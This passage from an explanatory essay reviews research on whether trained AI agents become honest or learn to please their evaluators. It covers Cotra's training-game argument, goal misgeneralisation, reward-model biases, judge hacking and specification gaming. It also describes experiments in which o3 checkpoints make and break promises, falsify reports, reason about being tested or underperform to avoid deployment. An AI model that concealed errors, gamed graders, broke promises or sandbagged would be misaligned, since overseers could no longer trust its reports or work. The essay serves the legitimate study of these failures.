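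Cotra thinks several obvious remedies would each only change what the agent has to predict. Developers might, for example, have the agent talk to eight-year-olds while eleven-year-olds judged its honesty, then to eleven-year-olds while fourteen-year-olds judged, and so on, hoping it would learn always to be honest. She thinks it would learn to behave as if the best-informed people the company could hire were always watching, and would still deceive them about whatever they got wrong. Asking the agent to justify its answers works well in mathematics, where people can check a proof, but in economics or politics it would favour the arguments people find convincing.

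She concludes that honesty can at best earn as much as playing the training game, and only if the agent could never tell during training that dishonesty would earn more. This is true if the agent's predictions are accurate, because an agent that always chooses the higher-earning act cannot earn less than an honest one. But an agent that predicts wrongly can earn less. If the assistant conceals an error because it thinks d is 0.05, and d is really 0.9, it earns −0.8 instead of the 0.6 it would earn by being honest. That loss of 1.4 is larger than the gains from four successful concealments, so the assistant has to be over 82% sure that an error is hard to find before concealing it is worth the risk.

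An agent that is bad at predicting people therefore does better by being honest, even when some evaluators are careless. Planted errors also help because they make it harder for the agent to be sure that cheating will work, and Cotra agrees that such tests would deter some kinds of cheating. Her argument becomes stronger as agents become more capable, because an agent that predicts people better finds more cases where it can be sure enough to cheat.

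### Why training might produce something else

Cues are simpler than evaluator models. To write an apology, an assistant only has to recognise the kind of message it is replying to, while an evaluator model must estimate what a particular person will check and how she will react. Højmark and colleagues mention two well-known failures in which a system learned a simple cue. An agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right, where the coin had always been. A program for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. In both cases a simple feature predicted success well enough in training that the training did little to push the network towards anything more complicated.

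A more basic objection is that training does not have to produce an agent like Cotra's, which tries to get as much reward as it can. Højmark and colleagues, citing a 2022 argument by Alex Turner, note that a model can reliably earn high reward without any concept of reward.

Turner's argument applies to algorithms such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly. The reward in these algorithms is a number that determines how strongly the network changes, and the change strengthens whatever processing led to the rewarded action. Suppose the assistant admits its error because it represents that the total is wrong and that the manager will rely on it. Approval then makes that processing more likely to lead to an admission next time. If the assistant admits the error because it represents that the manager will check the total against the source data, the same approval strengthens that processing instead.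 The reward does not automatically create a wish for reward in either case.

This also weakens the argument that because training selects agents for high reward, it must produce agents that want reward. The rewarded assistant also told the manager the truth, corrected the file and wrote politely, so training selected for those behaviours as well. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people want companionship, money or sex rather than as many descendants as possible. Cotra uses the same comparison and accepts that her imagined model might end up with motives other than reward.

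Some algorithms, such as TAMER, are designed to make approval the target. Cotra expects a language model to discover this strategy, but TAMER has it built in, so Turner's argument does not apply to TAMER.

Sotala's theory of human values, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), fits Turner's view. He suggests that values are concepts that cover the situations in which we have previously received rewards, and that we come to value those situations for their own sake. As indirect support, he describes an agent that learned to play Atari games from the score. In Space Invaders, its network represented positions with similar expected reward in similar ways, even when they looked different on the screen.

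On Sotala's theory, an assistant rewarded for admitting errors could come to value a concept such as "the manager knows the truth". The same rewarded situations also fit the concept "the manager is pleased with me". The theory explains how an agent might come to value something other than reward, but it does not predict which concept the agent will form.

Turner's argument is weaker for language models than for an agent that starts with no knowledge. Reward cannot strengthen thoughts about graders in a network that has never represented one. But a language model learns about graders and reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so such thoughts can occur early and lead to rewarded actions. Turner later acknowledged that he had not understood this in 2022, and that RLHF may well strengthen such thoughts. Cotra had made a similar point in her *Appendices*, suggesting that a model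 with this background might start aiming to maximise reward almost immediately.

Turner's argument also does little to address faulty reward. If the assistant conceals an error and evaluators approve, training strengthens whatever led to the concealment, whether that was a prediction of the verdict, a wish to avoid trouble or a habit of keeping messages short. In every case, concealment becomes more common. The argument does change the answer to underdetermination, because it makes the agent's reasons depend on what the agent was representing when it was rewarded.

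### Is it easier to seem honest than to be honest?

If the agent's early reasons matter, so does the order in which it learns things. An assistant that became honest before it learned to predict its evaluators might stay honest, and developers could try to stop training at that point. Byrnes, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, doubts this would work because he thinks "coming across as honest" is easier to learn than honesty. A learner that predicts what will happen next quickly gets evidence of how it comes across, because that affects how the other person reacts, but the manager may never react to a false belief she doesn't know she has.

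Byrnes was discussing a hypothetical AI that learns as a human brain does and finds people's approval rewarding. He adds that some of the occasions on which such an AI won approval might not involve honesty, but all would involve approval.

The calculation suggests that he is only partly right, because seeming honest can mean two things. The assistant can sound honest by apologising and using frank language, which is surely easier to learn than honesty. It can also conceal errors selectively, admitting only those that someone would find. Selective concealment requires everything honesty requires, including the ability to notice its own errors, plus an accurate estimate of what the manager will check. When d is always 0.9, an accurate estimate earns no extra reward and a poor one loses reward. An assistant would therefore probably learn to sound honest first, then to admit errors that people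 usually find, and last to conceal errors selectively, if its training contains enough unchecked errors to reward concealment.

The evidence from children is mixed. In the family studies described earlier, the youngest children were the least likely to follow their mother's rules in her absence. This fits the idea that children start behaving well in front of an evaluator before they do so alone. But a two-year-old who takes a forbidden toy may have forgotten the rule or been unable to resist, without estimating his chances of getting caught.

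Unlike children and Byrnes's imagined AI, language models don't learn either skill from scratch. Human writing contains plenty of honest people and successful liars, so the order may depend more on what the model tends to do at the start than on which skill is harder.

Others have argued that honesty has an advantage in training. People find it tiring to maintain a lie, so perhaps it is also simpler for a network to say what it represents as true than to keep a separate story for its evaluators. Cotra grants that a preference for simplicity might lead training to produce an honest model if honesty got almost as much reward as playing the training game. But she expects the gap in reward to be too large, and points out that people do lie when the stakes are high, as undercover agents do.

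A related hope is that early lessons last. Adults teach children not to steal while they are still easy to catch, and most children grow up unwilling to steal even when they could get away with it. Cotra replies that early training might equally instil other tendencies that happened to earn reward, such as curiosity, and that an aversion to deception would have to survive steady rewards for deceiving. The experiments on gpt-oss-20b support her second point, since character training only delayed harmful answers. But the researchers rewarded such answers in half of the prompts. In the example with 10% hard-to-find errors, an assistant that rarely tried concealment would seldom receive the reward that could reinforce it.

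Byrnes also describes his own honesty in a way that suggests how to test whether someone mainly wants approval. When he feels tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, which sounds like a prediction of other people's verdicts. But he worries about this even when the other person would hardly mind the lie, and he happily disagrees with people in public when he knows it will annoy them, as long as he is confident he is right. Someone who mainly wanted approval would not worry in the first situation and would avoid disagreeing in the second. Byrnes concludes that pride in being honest and correct matters more to him than fear of exposure.

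### What each view predicts

The three assistants would respond differently to changes in their situation, even if they had all earned the same reward in training.

| Change after training | Surface cue | Evaluator model | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can check the total | Apologises as usual, whether or not it corrects the figure | Conceals the error | Admits the error |
| Corrections now go in a form with no room for an apology | May leave the figure wrong | Corrects it if someone would notice | Corrects it |
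| The assistant learns that evaluators now punish admissions | Doesn't change until it receives new rewards | Stops admitting errors it can hide | Keeps admitting them, at least until new rewards change it |

A real model could combine all three and rely on different ones in different tasks. For example, the assistant might rely on honesty in conversation and on its evaluators' preferences when it writes code, where many automatic graders have scored its work.

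Cotra's argument implies that agents' behaviour will depend more on the verdict they expect as they become more capable and train on more varied tasks. She also expects that punishing the deceptions people discover will mainly teach an agent to avoid deceptions of that kind. Detected concealment would then fall, but it would also fall if the agent had become honest, so a fall is weak evidence for either explanation. She says she would change her mind if researchers could repeatedly and correctly predict that a model would fail to use an ability that its training rewards. For example, they might correctly predict that a model rewarded for approaching red objects would approach purple ones, even though it can recognise red.

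If Turner is right, agents that receive the same rewards can develop different motives, depending on what they represented when the rewards arrived. His view also predicts that most will care more about something that accompanied the reward than about the reward itself. Suppose the sales assistant discovers that it can record an approval without sending the manager anything. An agent that wants reward would do so, but one that had come to care about informing her would have little reason to and would still send the correction.

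If Byrnes's claim is right, models will sound honest early in training while still hiding errors that nobody checks, and further approval alone will not reliably stop them from hiding these errors. If the calculation is right, selective concealment will appear later, once the agent can tell which errors its evaluators miss. To distinguish between the two, researchers would have to test a model at several stages of training, using errors whose chance of being detected they control.

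## When do agents learn surface cues and evaluators' mistakes?

An agent can learn a surface cue if the cue coincides with reward throughout training and is easier to learn than what the designers intended. It can learn an evaluator's mistakes if they follow a pattern it can detect. It doesn't have to represent what the evaluator thinks in either case. The clearest example is the coin game mentioned earlier, which had no human evaluator.

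### The coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on many levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agents still dodged the enemies and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin.

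Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward was correct, but the agents learned the wrong goal because their training was consistent with more than one. They also scored badly once the coin moved, whereas an agent that exploits a faulty reward scores well.

Some agents still got the coin because it happened to be in their way. *CoinRun* (2023) compared a trained agent with a program that only moved and jumped to the right. The program got the coin 55.5% of the time, and the trained agent got it only slightly more often.

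In training the coin stood next to a wall, so the agents might have been heading for the wall. To check, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that an agent could pass through. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. Yet the *critic*, PPO's extra network for estimating future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The two networks had learned different cues from the same rewards, and neither had learned to look for the coin.

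Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. More variety was needed in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to reach cheese near the top right corner. The mouse kept relying on location until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area. To use this method, designers also have to know which feature to vary.

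A cue can also be a useful step towards the goal. Another agent trained in mazes where keys were scarce and earned rewards only for opening chests. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

### A hand in front of the camera

Mistaken rewards led to a similar result in an early experiment with human feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots by having people choose between pairs of short video clips. OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines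 to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

The robot didn't need any idea of an evaluator to "trick the evaluators", as the post says agents like this do. It started with random movements and only had to discover that one position of the hand scored well. The white lines corrected the evaluators' mistake, so that position no longer earned a reward.

People judged only a small part of what these agents did. To teach one agent a backflip, an evaluator spent less than an hour making about 900 comparisons, while the agent practised for about 70 simulated hours. A reward model trained on the comparisons scored this practice. The agent could therefore learn the reward model's mistakes as well as the evaluator's.

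### What reward models favour

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) changed one feature of an answer at a time to find out which features raise a reward model's score. They had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more like a list, more flattering, vaguer or fuller of jargon, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They used 100 questions per feature, and three people judged each pair of answers.

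Four reward models scored the answer with a list higher in 89.5% of cases and the longer answer higher in 60.1%. Across all five features, their choices differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time. For lists, they differed only about 15% of the time, because people liked the lists too, but for jargon and vagueness they differed more than half the time. General-purpose language models used as judges chose the flattering answer in about 75–85% of cases, while people chose it in about half.

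The training data is part of the cause. In a sample of the human comparisons used to train these reward models, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer had any, and the list 65.5% of the time when only one answer was a list. People may have preferred many of those answers for other reasons, such as expertise or clear organisation, but a reward model can learn to give higher scores for the jargon or the list format itself.

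Reinforcement learning can then magnify these preferences, as in the earlier RLHF example. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a preference of 54.4% corresponds to a score difference of 0.18. With β = 0.1 in the RLHF objective, the exact solution would multiply the odds of the answer with jargon over the plain one by about six. A preference of 65.5% would multiply the odds of the list by about 600, though real training rarely goes that far.

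Reward models can respond to even more trivial features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists exclamation marks, bold text and the number of paragraphs. Correcting one feature at a time may not help much. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models usually rely on several cues that occur together, so if developers penalise one, training pushes the agent towards the others. Some cues are also informative. In earlier work that the paper cites, two methods of removing the preference for length made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

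Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test confident tone, but *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) covers a related problem. In it, a customer-service agent describes its plan and ends with a polished confirmation although the booking failed. A standard language-model judge passed 17.3% of failed attempts in the paper's tests. The tests did not vary tone separately, so they don't show how many of the judge's mistakes were due to tone.

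### When the score rises and quality does not

If developers train an agent against an imperfect score for long enough, its real performance may improve at first and then fall while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. In some recent experiments, there was hardly any initial improvement.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a language model answer primary-school maths problems, judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, and train on its verdicts. The model had to answer without working through the problem, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but still only about 20% were correct. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's acceptance rate did not increase in the same way.

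The wrong answers contained faulty arithmetic but were neatly laid out and shorter than before, so the model had not simply learned to write more. They also fooled judges from other companies. The judge accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers when it had to work out and commit to its own answer first, compared with 71.9% when it was told to solve the problem and compare but did not have to commit to an answer.

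In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models against judges of various sizes. The table shows results for the smaller model with three of the judges, before training and after 150 steps.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
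| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The strongest of these judges still accepted some plain errors. In one such answer, the larger model got every step right until the last, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. As a control, Wang rewarded correct answers directly. This raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, so the judges' rewards explain why that model had not improved. The smaller model did not clearly improve even with correct rewards, but it got worse with two of the judges in the table.

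### What students inherit from a judge

An agent may memorise its evaluator's particular mistakes during training, or learn a general rule from them and apply it to new cases. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, investigated this in 814 training runs. They trained two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A model received a reward of 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the grader was more than 50% likely to accept the answer. Each model was trained on 750 questions and tested on about 750 others.

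Five of the graders were language models that had no answer key and estimated the probability that an answer was correct. At the usual threshold of 0.5, a judge built on Qwen3.5 accepted 70–80% of answers, many of them wrong, and its students learned to answer everything. The researchers raised the judges' thresholds to teach students to leave some questions unanswered. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained student's answers, and the Qwen judge rejected any answer from Llama that it rated less than about 98% likely to be correct.

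A judge's mistakes about single answers had little effect beyond the training questions. On those questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. Students also gained little from a grader's knowledge. Even students trained with the answer key were no better at choosing which new questions to answer than the untrained student when it sampled 32 answers and declined to answer if they disagreed.

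The judge's mistakes about a whole kind of question had a different effect. Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 former states on the researchers' test list, such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. After training with the strict Qwen judge, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of them, though it still named the capitals of present-day countries. Only 17 of the 750 training questions were about former states. Llama had answered twelve correctly, and the judge had rejected eleven of those answers. Llama still had most of the knowledge after training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

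### Planting the errors by hand

These results alone do not show that the twelve verdicts caused the refusals, since the judge might have influenced the student in some other way. Yue and Vance therefore built graders whose errors they chose. One copied the rejections of another judge, Mistral, with no judge involved in training. Training with this grader produced the same pattern of refusals, so the verdicts were enough to cause it.

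They then changed only this grader's verdicts on the twelve former-state answers. When the grader rejected none of them, Llama refused to give 31% of the unseen former-state capitals. It refused 85% when the grader rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all twelve. Qwen's refusals rose from 15% to 41% and then 76%. With a version of the grader that accepted as many answers overall as the answer key does, changing the same twelve verdicts raised Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%.

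Other planted errors show which mistakes an agent can generalise. The table gives the effect on new questions as a share of the effect on training questions.

| Error planted in the grader | Share that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepting wrong answers picked by an arbitrary formula | 0.01 |
| Rejecting right answers on a random half of the questions of each type | 0.04 |
| Copying a strict judge's rejections | 0.26 |
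| Accepting long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejecting right answers to certain types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

Students could not detect any rule behind the first two errors, so they had nothing to apply to new questions. They could recognise a long answer or a type of question without knowing anything about the grader.

The students also treated the two kinds of question more differently than their judges did. The OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's right answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones, while the student it trained refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones. The rewards can explain much of this. At the judge's rejection rates, always answering would earn 0.16 per question about former states and 0.54 per question about present-day ones, compared with 0.5 for "I don't know". A student that considered only the kind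 of question would therefore do best to refuse every question about former states and answer every question about present-day ones.

The same arithmetic may explain why four rejections had such a large effect. If a grader rejected those four answers and the five former-state answers that Llama got wrong, Llama would earn an average of 8/17, or 0.47, by answering all 17 questions. It would earn slightly more by refusing them all.

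Developers could easily miss a loss like this, because the judges' students refused about as many questions overall as students whose graders were equally strict but rejected answers at random. A majority vote of five judges caused the same loss because the judges shared the same doubts. Rewarding a student for agreeing with the majority of its own answers from before training avoided most of the loss, and these students refused 9–11% of the former-state capitals.

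The evidence is strong for this task but covers only short factual answers. Yue and Vance noticed the judges' doubts about former states before they wrote the list of capitals, although they later found a similar loss with questions about which country a place is in. They could not test the effect on open-ended requests, because the judges' wrong rejections there didn't fall into categories. In moral training, evaluators who wrongly disapprove when an assistant honestly admits one kind of error, such as a mistake in currency conversion, might teach it to stop admitting errors of that kind. Its honesty in other cases could look unchanged.

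### Specification gaming after reasoning training

Training with automatic graders can also produce habits that spread to quite different tasks. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) studied *specification gaming*, their term for reward hacking that includes exploiting a scoring rule after training. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, the model had to summarise several articles, but one file was empty and a loose check accepted any summary in the right format. Models sometimes invented a summary instead of reporting the empty file.

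In each of four pairs of models, the version that had undergone reinforcement learning for reasoning exploited the scoring more often than the version from before that training. The relative increase ranged from 32% to 170% across the pairs, and averaged 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. The training had used maths and coding problems that a program could check, which suggests that the effect was strongest in tasks like those used in training but also appeared elsewhere.

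The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding exploits, because some of the earlier models weren't capable enough to cheat in the harder settings and the researchers didn't know how often the training had rewarded cheating. The later models also mentioned facts relevant to exploiting the score more often, such as what the check would accept. They may have started to reason about this more, or only to write down more of their reasoning.

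### Telling a cue from an evaluator model

A sales assistant that conceals errors only in footnotes, which its reviewers never read, may be responding to the footnote or predicting that nobody will look there. An experimenter can tell these explanations apart with two changes.

1. **Change the cue and keep the evaluator the same.** Move the error to an appendix that, as the assistant knows, the reviewer also skips. If the assistant relies on the footnote as a cue, it should now admit the error. If it relies on an evaluator model, it should still conceal it.
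2. **Change what the assistant believes about the evaluator and keep the cue the same.** Leave the error in the footnote, but let the assistant learn that this reviewer reads footnotes. If it relies on the cue, it should still conceal the error. If it relies on an evaluator model, it should admit it.

The assistant may rely on both, in which case each change should have some effect. The experimenter must also ensure that the new information doesn't become a cue itself. In the experiment where users claimed to be graders, Khursheed and colleagues had rewarded the model for complying with that claim. It is safer to use information that the model was never rewarded for acting on, and to check that the model has taken it in.

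Langosco and colleagues made the first change by moving the coin, but their agents had no evaluator to form beliefs about. Bharadwaj and colleagues also changed cues, but they tested the judges and not the agents those judges would train. Zhou and Wang changed the reward. Their results show that training against a judge can produce convincing errors, but not whether the model predicts the judge's reaction.

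Yue and Vance changed the grader's verdicts but did not separately change what the students believed about the grader. Their students refused many answers that their own judge would have accepted, which is evidence against the students having a detailed model of that judge. A rough model, such as "this grader doubts answers about former states", would be hard to distinguish from a rule about former states. One could distinguish them by telling a student that a new grader accepts such answers and seeing whether it starts giving them again.

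Some of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings come closer to the second change. In one, a customer-service model had to send every customer a link to rate its performance, and the researchers measured whether it omitted the link more often for hostile customers than for friendly ones. But hostile customers also write differently, so the cue changed along with the likely verdict. Højmark and colleagues kept the task the same and changed only what the model believed about its grader.

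## Do language models act on beliefs about their evaluators?

Some language models act on beliefs about their evaluators, at least in tests where they write code or choose between honesty and finishing a task. The best evidence is a July 2026 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The researchers gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. One copy then broke a promise in most trials, while the other usually kept it. Other evidence comes from what models write about graders in their chains of thought and from their internal activity, but is harder to interpret.

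### What models represent about users

A model that predicts its evaluators needs some representation of other people, and researchers have found such representations of ordinary users. They often look for these representations with a *linear probe*, a simple formula that predicts a fact, such as a user's age, from the network's internal numbers, or *activations*. If the formula works on new conversations, the activations contain information about that fact. In 2024, Chen and colleagues used probes to estimate users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a chat version of Llama 2. When they altered the activations to change these estimates, the model's answers changed too.

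Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes similar probes for emotions, built from the model's activations on invented stories whose characters felt a particular emotion. The representations of negative emotions became strongly active when a user was distressed. However, the same representations apply to any character in the text, including the assistant, so the model may represent that someone is upset without representing the user's feelings separately.

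A model could use an estimate of someone's education to explain an error more clearly, or to single out people who are easy to mislead. But an estimate of a user's traits is different from a prediction of what she will check or approve of, and these probes don't show that the model uses its estimates to win approval.

### A model trained to please reward models

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately built a model that acts on beliefs about its evaluators. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), they trained it on invented documents about biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases but not others. The model exploited the omitted biases too. Habits learned from exploiting the first set would not have covered these cases, so the model must have used what it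 had learned from the documents about reward models.

The researchers then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model without telling them its objective. Three teams succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model and had no access to its training data or internal activity.

The study shows that a model can learn about its evaluators from text and apply what it learned to new cases. Marks and colleagues trained the model to do this, so the study doesn't show that ordinary training produces the tendency. Højmark and colleagues used a closely related method to look for it in models that nobody had trained to please a grader.

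### Changing the belief without stating it

The simplest way to change what a model believes about its grader is to state the new belief in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues did this by adding a note to programming questions. The note described the style the grader rewards and an opposite style that someone else prefers. Models often ignored it unless the prompt also told them to think about it. Some recognised the conflict as a test. One reasoned that it should follow the users' preference because graders would reward that, so it would have looked loyal to users while acting on a belief about its evaluators.

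The researchers therefore put the belief into the model's training, using a technique called *synthetic document fine-tuning*. The experiment has four steps.

1. The researchers choose two equally good ways to do something. In the programming language Python, for example, one can build a list in a single line, called a list comprehension, or with a longer for-loop.
2. A language model writes about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, set in a world where the grader rewards comprehensions. It writes an equal number in which another authority, such as users, prefers for-loops.
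3. The researchers train one copy of the model on both sets of documents. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, so that the grader rewards for-loops and users prefer comprehensions.
4. They give both copies the same programming tasks, with no mention of anyone's preferences, and count how often each copy uses comprehensions.

The result is a gap between the two copies:

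gap = (rate when the grader rewards comprehensions) − (rate when the grader rewards for-loops)

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%. The gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be zero if both copies ignored the documents, and negative if they followed the users.

The opposing authority is necessary because a model can infer one party's wishes from another's. In early trials, the documents described only one authority's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European Union law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and switched to comprehensions. Similarly, a model might adopt the grader's style because it thinks users will like it. It can't do so for that reason if it believes users prefer the opposite.

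The documents describe what each authority prefers but never how AI models respond, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. No one rewarded the copies for following the grader either, unlike in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment with users who claimed to be graders.

### Does the method find the right authority?

Before relying on the gap, Højmark and colleagues tested it on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap against users was 81 points.

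The version trained to please users did less well on the other three sets of tasks, where it slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already tended to favour the grader and this version had learned its intended preference least thoroughly. The explanation is plausible, since the training did shift the gaps towards users, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result.

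They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained separately. Redwood rewarded these models for any code that passed its tests, and they learned to pass by changing the test files. The table gives the average gap in the grader's favour for comprehensions on short Python tasks.

| Model | Original version | After reward-hacking training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
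| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents about coding style never mentioned changing test files. If the models had learned only to change test files, there would be little reason to expect them to respond more to a grader's preferences about for-loops. The increase suggests that they learned something more general about satisfying graders. Redwood also noticed that its gpt-oss model took to reward hacking more strongly than its Kimi model did, which matches the difference in the table. But on one of the other three sets of tasks, the Kimi reward hacker's gaps were smaller than the original model's or even negative, and these results were very uncertain.

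### Honesty in the training of o3

Højmark and colleagues then studied four checkpoints (saved versions) of o3 from a part of its training that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They began with coding style, specifically comprehensions, quotation marks and error handling. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. EU law was a control because it should matter little to a model writing code.

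The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, grew during training. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more obedient to anyone their documents described. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on a standard set of programming exercises. On tasks that combined code with an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

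To test honesty, the researchers wrote new documents about agents that could not finish a task without breaking a rule. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other version reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave the copies a programming task that required a restricted editing tool. To get access, a copy had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. The table shows how often the copies made the promise and then broke it.

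| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one.

Before the late checkpoint had seen any of the documents, it already broke promises about as often as the copy that ended at 87%, so the documents did not teach it to do so. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. In that condition, the model kept its promise 91% of the time, even though the documents also described a leadership that wanted the task finished by any means. If its honesty had depended on what its developers wanted, the two results should have been reversed.

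The early checkpoint broke its promise less often in both conditions than it had before the fine-tuning. The researchers suspect this is because both sets of documents discussed honesty at length, which made it more prominent. Comparing the two copies with each other reduces this problem, since both were trained on documents about honesty.

The same documents had a similar effect in a second test, where a model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying official reports. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

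In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership objected to broken promises. It then considered whether the grader would pass an honest admission of failure, decided that the unit tests would fail, and planned to make the promise and break it, which it called "explicit deception". The researchers picked this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way. The rates in the table don't depend on reading the model's reasoning.

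### Other explanations for the growing gap

Every checkpoint answered accurately when the researchers asked directly about the authorities' preferences, so the late checkpoint's larger gap probably doesn't come from learning the documents better. The late checkpoint also wrote longer chains of thought, which gave it more chances to recall the documents, but its gap was still larger when the researchers compared chains of similar length.

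A more serious difficulty is that the later checkpoints mentioned the documents more often while working. The gap still grew when the researchers counted only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, but few answers qualified, including at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers in each of ten sets of tasks.

The models also wrote about the grader's preferences far more than about anyone else's, which they hardly ever mentioned. A copy might therefore follow the grader because it remembers only the grader's preference, without weighing it against the developers' wishes. In other models, what they remembered depended partly on whom they had been trained to please. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to please OpenAI's leadership correctly recalled what EU law favoured only 27% of the time. When the researchers trained it on the EU documents without the competing ones about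 the leadership, it recalled this every time.

A model may think of its grader first and forget its developers, or it may knowingly choose the grader over them. Even in the first case it is acting on a belief about an evaluator. The coding results can't separate the two cases well, but the transcript about the broken promise shows that a model can knowingly choose the grader, because the model mentioned the leadership's view before acting against it.

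The results also conflict with the earlier trials that stated the preferences in the prompt. In those trials, both checkpoints leaned towards the grader, but the late one leaned no further than the early one, and on many comparisons leaned less. Højmark and colleagues distrust the prompt method partly because it failed to show the increase they expected, which would be a weak reason on its own. They also found that the late checkpoint followed prompt instructions less reliably and reasoned more about whether it was being tested, both of which would distort the prompt method's results. Still, because the two methods disagree, the evidence for an increase during training depends on the fine-tuning method.

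The method has further limits. The researchers revised their documents and training many times to get reliable results, so finding no gap in a new model might only mean that the documents didn't work. Fine-tuning could also change a model in unintended ways. The o3 results come from a single training run, and the experiment did not include the released o3, which had safety training. However, the original gpt-oss-120b, which is a released model, had a gap of 33 points on comprehensions.

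Future models may also notice that their beliefs are artificial. Programs and people searched about 80,000 answers for signs of this and found one example, in which a reward-hacking model briefly wondered whether the information about grading was a red herring. The search would have missed any doubts that models didn't write down.

### What models write about being graded

In March 2026, OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a study of the same part of o3's training. In role-playing games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to decide what a character does. The researchers use the word for a language model's reasoning about grading or monitoring that is outside the scenario in the prompt. For example, a model asked to file reports for a company is metagaming if it reasons about how someone will score the conversation.

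Metagaming became more common during training, both in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and in ability tests. A narrower form, in which the model recognised that its alignment was being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples in the alignment tests, although the training contained no such tests. It stayed at zero in the ability tests.

Longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase, because metagaming rose steadily in the test with falsified reports while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. Incentives also mattered. In another test, the model learned that a high score on a quiz would prevent its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose, and its reasoning about evaluation increased over training. That reasoning did not increase when a *low* score would prevent deployment, although the model was told in both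 prompts that this was an evaluation.

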